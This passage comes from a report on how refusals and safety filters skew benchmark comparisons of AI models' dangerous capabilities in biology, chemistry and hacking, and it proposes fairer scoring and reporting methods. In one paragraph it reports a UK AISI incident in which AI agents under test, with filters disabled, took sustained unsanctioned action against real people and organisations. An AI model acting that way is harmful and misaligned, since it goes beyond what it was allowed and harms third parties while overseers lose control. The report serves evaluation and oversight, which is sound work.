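Other published comparisons don't establish how far behind open-weight models are in biology and chemistry. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, but doesn't give a separate figure for biology. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is six months older, but it was rating overall capability. BioSecBench-Function gives no lag in months.

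The evidence therefore supports the claim that open-weight models trail in at least some of the harder parts of biology, but it doesn't support a single estimate of the lag in months. For chemistry, it doesn't support even a range. SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines its tests using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. The new index could eventually give a better estimate for biology, if the closed models' scores come from versions that answer the questions.

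As in hacking, closed models' refusals are likely to make the published lags too short. Leaving out models that refused too often to be scored can have the same effect. Refusals by open-weight models have the opposite effect, which may matter more as developers make these models stricter. Their refusal rates are also no more stable than those of closed models. gpt-oss 120B refused 47.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in the test by Marshall and colleagues and 61.3% in Reflection's.

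## How can a comparison be made fair?

Evaluators can prevent refusals before a test or adjust the scores for them afterwards. Preventing refusals lets them measure ability directly, but they usually need the developer's help to do it. Anyone can adjust the scores afterwards, but the result is either a range or a single number that depends on an assumption about tasks the model never attempted.

### Testing every model with safeguards off

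In *safeguards-off testing*, the developer disables or reduces a model's safeguards for the evaluator. If every model then attempts every task, refusals can't affect the ranking. UK AISI and CAISI came close to this when they compared Kimi K3 with American models whose filters were off.

The method assumes that a model is equally capable without its safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives a counterexample. OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two such tests with its safety measures than without them, perhaps because training a model to stop refusing can damage it. An evaluator can check for damage by giving both versions the tasks that the public version answers. If the version without safeguards does clearly worse on those tasks, its total score probably understates what the model can do.

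Government institutes can often test this way because developers have agreed to it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with leading developers and reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

Such tests carry their own risks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute disables some safety filters and gives models access to the open internet to find out what they can do. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The disabled filters may not have been the cause, but the incident helps explain why developers are careful about who gets models with filters disabled.

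Independent evaluators usually have to test the public version. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and found that developers restrict access because they fear theft of their models and trade secrets. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and Casper (2026) add that outside evaluators often get little information and time. They distinguish three levels of access, from "black-box", where the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, to "white-box", which includes the model's parameters. A capability comparison needs only black-box access to an unfiltered version, so the developer wouldn't have to share the parameters.

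The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign it must give independent evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations. But a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Hurel and colleagues also note that the code provides for unmitigated versions only "where appropriate", and that "sufficient access" has no agreed meaning.

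Some private evaluators get versions of models with the safeguards turned off. OpenAI, for example, disabled its biology filters for SecureBio. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though there are questions about the field's independence. Apollo Research, an evaluator, calls current access insufficient in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) and argues for evaluators with the same access as a company's employees.

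A comparison between developers isn't fair if only one of them provides a version without safeguards. Suppose models X and Y would both score 70% without safeguards, but their public versions both refuse 20% of the tasks. The public versions both score 56%, which understates their ability but correctly shows them as equal. If only X's developer provides a version without safeguards, X scores 70% and Y scores 56%, a 14-point gap between equally capable models.

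A similar mismatch can arise between closed and open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters in place, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters. This is sensible because the index is meant to simulate a motivated attacker. But if a closed model refuses more often, the reason may be the filter rather than the model. A capability test with the same set-up would favour the open-weight models.

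### Reporting a range

An evaluator who can't prevent refusals can still work out how much they might matter. A model would have solved somewhere between none and all of the tasks it refused, so:

**delivered score ≤ ability ≤ delivered score + refusal rate**

This needs no assumption about why the model refused. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the approach to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. The range is exactly as wide as the share of missing answers. Here it is for three models:

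| Model | Delivered score | Refusal rate | Range for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 30% | 49% to 79% |
| B | 53.9% | 2% | 53.9% to 55.9% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 40% to 45% |

C ranks last however the models would have done on the refused tasks, because its best case (45%) is below A's worst case (49%). But A could be almost 7 points worse than B or 25 points better, so the ranges don't show which of the two is better.

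An evaluator can settle the comparison by assuming that A would have solved at least 23% of the tasks it refused, which would put A at least level with B's best case (49 + 0.23 × 30 = 55.9). This assumption is modest, because A solved 70% of the tasks it answered and would need only about a third of that success rate on the ones it refused. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing would be enough, since it would earn A another 7.5 points on average. The evaluator can publish the range together with such an assumption, so that readers can decide whether they believe it.

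Anyone who knows the delivered score and the refusal rate can calculate the range, but several things can go wrong:

- **The range can be too wide to use.** Fable 5.1's results on SRE Bench are an example.
- **The evaluator may not have counted refusals separately.** *JMed48k* scores refusals, unreadable replies and software errors all as incorrect. With a rule like this, readers need a separate refusal count to calculate the upper limit.
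- **Some refusals may look like wrong answers.** If a model withholds the key detail without openly refusing, the upper limit comes out too low.
- **Fallback answers may be included.** The lower limit has to be the model's own score, not a blended one.
- **Chance adds further error.** On a test of 100 tasks, the 4-point gap between C's best case and A's worst case is smaller than the typical chance error of about 7 points. On 2,500 tasks, that error would be about 1.4 points.

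### Scoring only attempted tasks

Leaving out refused tasks gives a single score, but that score is too high if the model refuses mostly hard tasks. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks. A strict model would solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones if it attempted them all, but it refuses 40 of the hard ones. A permissive model attempts everything and solves 84% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. With refusals left out, the strict model scores 80% and the permissive model 70%, although the strict model would score only 60% if it attempted every task.

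| | Strict model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on all 100 tasks | 60% | 70% |
| Delivered score | 48% | 70% |
| Score on the tasks it attempted | 80% (48 of 60) | 70% (70 of 100) |
| Score on the 60 tasks both attempted | 80% | 79.3% |

Scoring each model on the tasks it attempted puts the strict model 10 points ahead, although it is really 10 points behind. Using only the tasks that both models attempted gives them the same questions but still puts the strict model slightly ahead. Easy tasks now make up 83% of the test instead of half, and the permissive model's advantage on hard tasks almost disappears.

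The shared set also shrinks as the comparison includes more models. If ten models each refused 20% of the tasks independently, only about 11% would be left. Refusals usually overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but one very strict model can remove most of a test. On the drug-research benchmark in LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, adding Fable 5.1 to a comparison would leave at most 7 of the 100 tasks, which could change every other model's score.

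The tasks that no model refused may also cover different subjects from the full set. Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's long tasks and nearly all those about pathogens, but none about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. A comparison limited to the shared tasks would mostly test subjects that nobody considers dangerous.

This method requires only the results for each task and works reasonably well when refusals are rare. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, recommends reporting the share of questions answered alongside accuracy, because no single measure captures everything.

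### Filling the gaps with a statistical model

Item response theory, the method behind CAISI's capability scale, treats each result as correct or incorrect, so an evaluator using it must either count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out as missing.

Scoring refusals as wrong answers makes the strict model look less capable and the refused tasks look harder. Suppose ten equally capable models would each have a 50% chance of solving a hacking task. If four refuse, the expected number of models that solve it falls from five to three. If other tasks have already established the models' capability, this task will look about 147 points harder on CAISI's scale than it is. A new model tested only on such tasks would then get a capability estimate about 147 points too high. Evaluators should watch for this when they test a model on part of a benchmark and estimate the rest, as CAISI did for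 DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score.

Leaving refusals out is safe if they are unrelated to difficulty. Suppose the strict model in the table had refused 20 easy and 20 hard tasks. Fitting CAISI's version of the theory to the two models would then give the correct scores for the full test, 60% and 70%.

But the strict model refused 40 hard tasks and no easy ones. With those refusals left out, the same calculation gives it 67.5% and the permissive model 70%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2.5. This happens because the method assumes that a task is equally hard for every model. It therefore judges the hard tasks by the permissive model's results, even though the strict model is much worse at them. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would have widened the gap to 22 points.

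Psychologists have tried to solve this problem for exams. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) describes methods that estimate both each person's ability and their tendency to skip questions. If the two are correlated, ignoring the skipped questions biases the results. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analyses an exam in which willingness to answer depended strongly on ability for some questions, mostly in mathematics, but only weakly in logic and verbal comprehension. Ignoring the missing answers changed which ability group some people were assigned to.

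Applied to AI models, this method might count refusals as a sign of ability, because developers often put the strictest safeguards on their most capable models. A developer could then raise a weak model's estimated ability just by adding a filter.

No statistical method can recover ability from refusals alone. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) estimates how well a system would have done if it couldn't decline. The estimate requires that every question has some chance of getting an answer, and that declining is unrelated to success once the evaluator accounts for what is known about the question. A filter that blocks every request for a working attack breaks the first condition, and extra test runs won't help because the filter will block those too.

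NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions and mix up different kinds of performance. An evaluator who uses a statistical model should therefore publish the estimates with refusals counted both ways, to show whether the ranking depends on how refusals are treated.

### Using harmless substitute tasks

An evaluator can also choose tasks that need similar skills but that filters are less likely to block. Dombrowski and colleagues used WMDP partly because models rarely refuse its nearly 4,000 questions. They also knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

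Anyone can give a test made of substitute tasks to the public versions of models, and the scores will mostly reflect ability at those tasks. The toolkit's method of taking the model's most likely option as its answer is harder to use on closed models because it requires the model's internal probabilities, which evaluators with only black-box access don't get.

The method assumes that models which do better on the substitute task also do better on the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking this for tests of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. Researchers would measure how much AI helps on many pairs of substitute and real tasks, then calculate the correlation between the two. The paper recommends a minimum of 0.25.

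This is too low for ranking models. If models' scores on a substitute and on the real task were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.25, the substitute would put two models in the right order only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also works through an example in which a substitute has an 88% chance of being good enough, but the example's numbers are illustrative, not measured.

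Properly checking a substitute test against the real tasks requires access to those tasks and to models that will attempt them. A government institute could run both on a few models with their safeguards turned off and publish the correlation between the scores without revealing the tasks. Other evaluators could then use the substitute with more confidence, at least until models changed enough to make the check out of date.

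Harmless tasks can still trigger filters if they mention alarming subjects, as Wintermute and colleagues found with routine biology research. Making a task bland enough to avoid the filters may also make it too easy, like RAND's fluorescent-protein task. A harmless substitute also leaves the hazardous details untested. A model whose developer removed dangerous material from its training data may do well on general biology but know little about pathogens.

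### Keeping a trend consistent

A fair trend needs the same test conditions at every date, or a way to adjust for changes. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to record the model version, provider and settings, and to say whether safeguards were on and why. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, and builds on a US government draft introduced in CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

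The network warns that providers can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from total scores. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. When a model refuses tasks, such a difference may mean only that the developer tested it with safeguards off.

Testers should record the date and the whole access path: the service or host, the harness, the system prompt and any fallback. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused more often in the Pi harness than in Claude Code on every benchmark, while Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. On those non-biosecurity benchmarks, a tester who used only Pi would see a larger rise in refusals from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 than one who used only Claude Code.

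When test conditions change, the evaluator should retest older models under the new conditions. In the earlier example of four successive versions, retesting version 3 with safeguards off would have removed the false 21-point jump. If an old model is no longer available, the evaluator can mark a break in the series and show the earlier scores as ranges.

Testers can also run a fixed set of sensitive prompts every month, so that a sudden change in the refusal rate alerts them to a new filter. An open-weight model is a useful control because testers can keep its parameters and rerun it on the same machine. If its score stays the same while a closed model's score changes, the test software is unlikely to be the cause. The control can't show whether the closed model's developer changed the filter or the model.

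### A reporting checklist

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which safeguards were active in each test and, where refusals affected the results, how far they did so, for example by giving the number of refused items. They also recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. A fair comparison should report the following for every model:

1. The exact version, test date and access path.
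2. Which safeguards were on, and why.
3. How many tasks the model refused in each subject, and how the evaluator identified refusals and partial answers.
4. The delivered score and the upper limit for ability.
5. Any fallback model, the number of tasks it handled and the score without its help.
6. For a trend, which older models the evaluator retested and when.

None of the following evaluators fully meets this list in the comparisons described here, but some come close:

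| Evaluator | What it reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, on Fable 5.1 | Settings, fallback models, and scores with and without fallback on several benchmarks | Fallback counts for some of those benchmarks; its SRE Bench ranking uses the blended score |
| UK AISI and CAISI, on Kimi K3 | The state of the safeguards on both sides, and the reason for disabling filters | The names of the leading American models and a count of any remaining refusals |
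| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Detailed settings, token limits and a check against the developer's own results | The state of the American models' safeguards and the refusal counts |
| Artificial Analysis, on Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | A blended score and the share of tasks that went to the fallback model | A score without fallback |

Among specialist benchmarks, BioSecBench-Function comes closest to allowing a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues publish refusal rates and scores under both rules, which is enough to calculate a range for each model's ability. Claude Opus 5's ability on the benchmark is between 42.3% and 59.3%, and Grok 4.6's is between 44.1% and 44.7%, so either model could be the better one.
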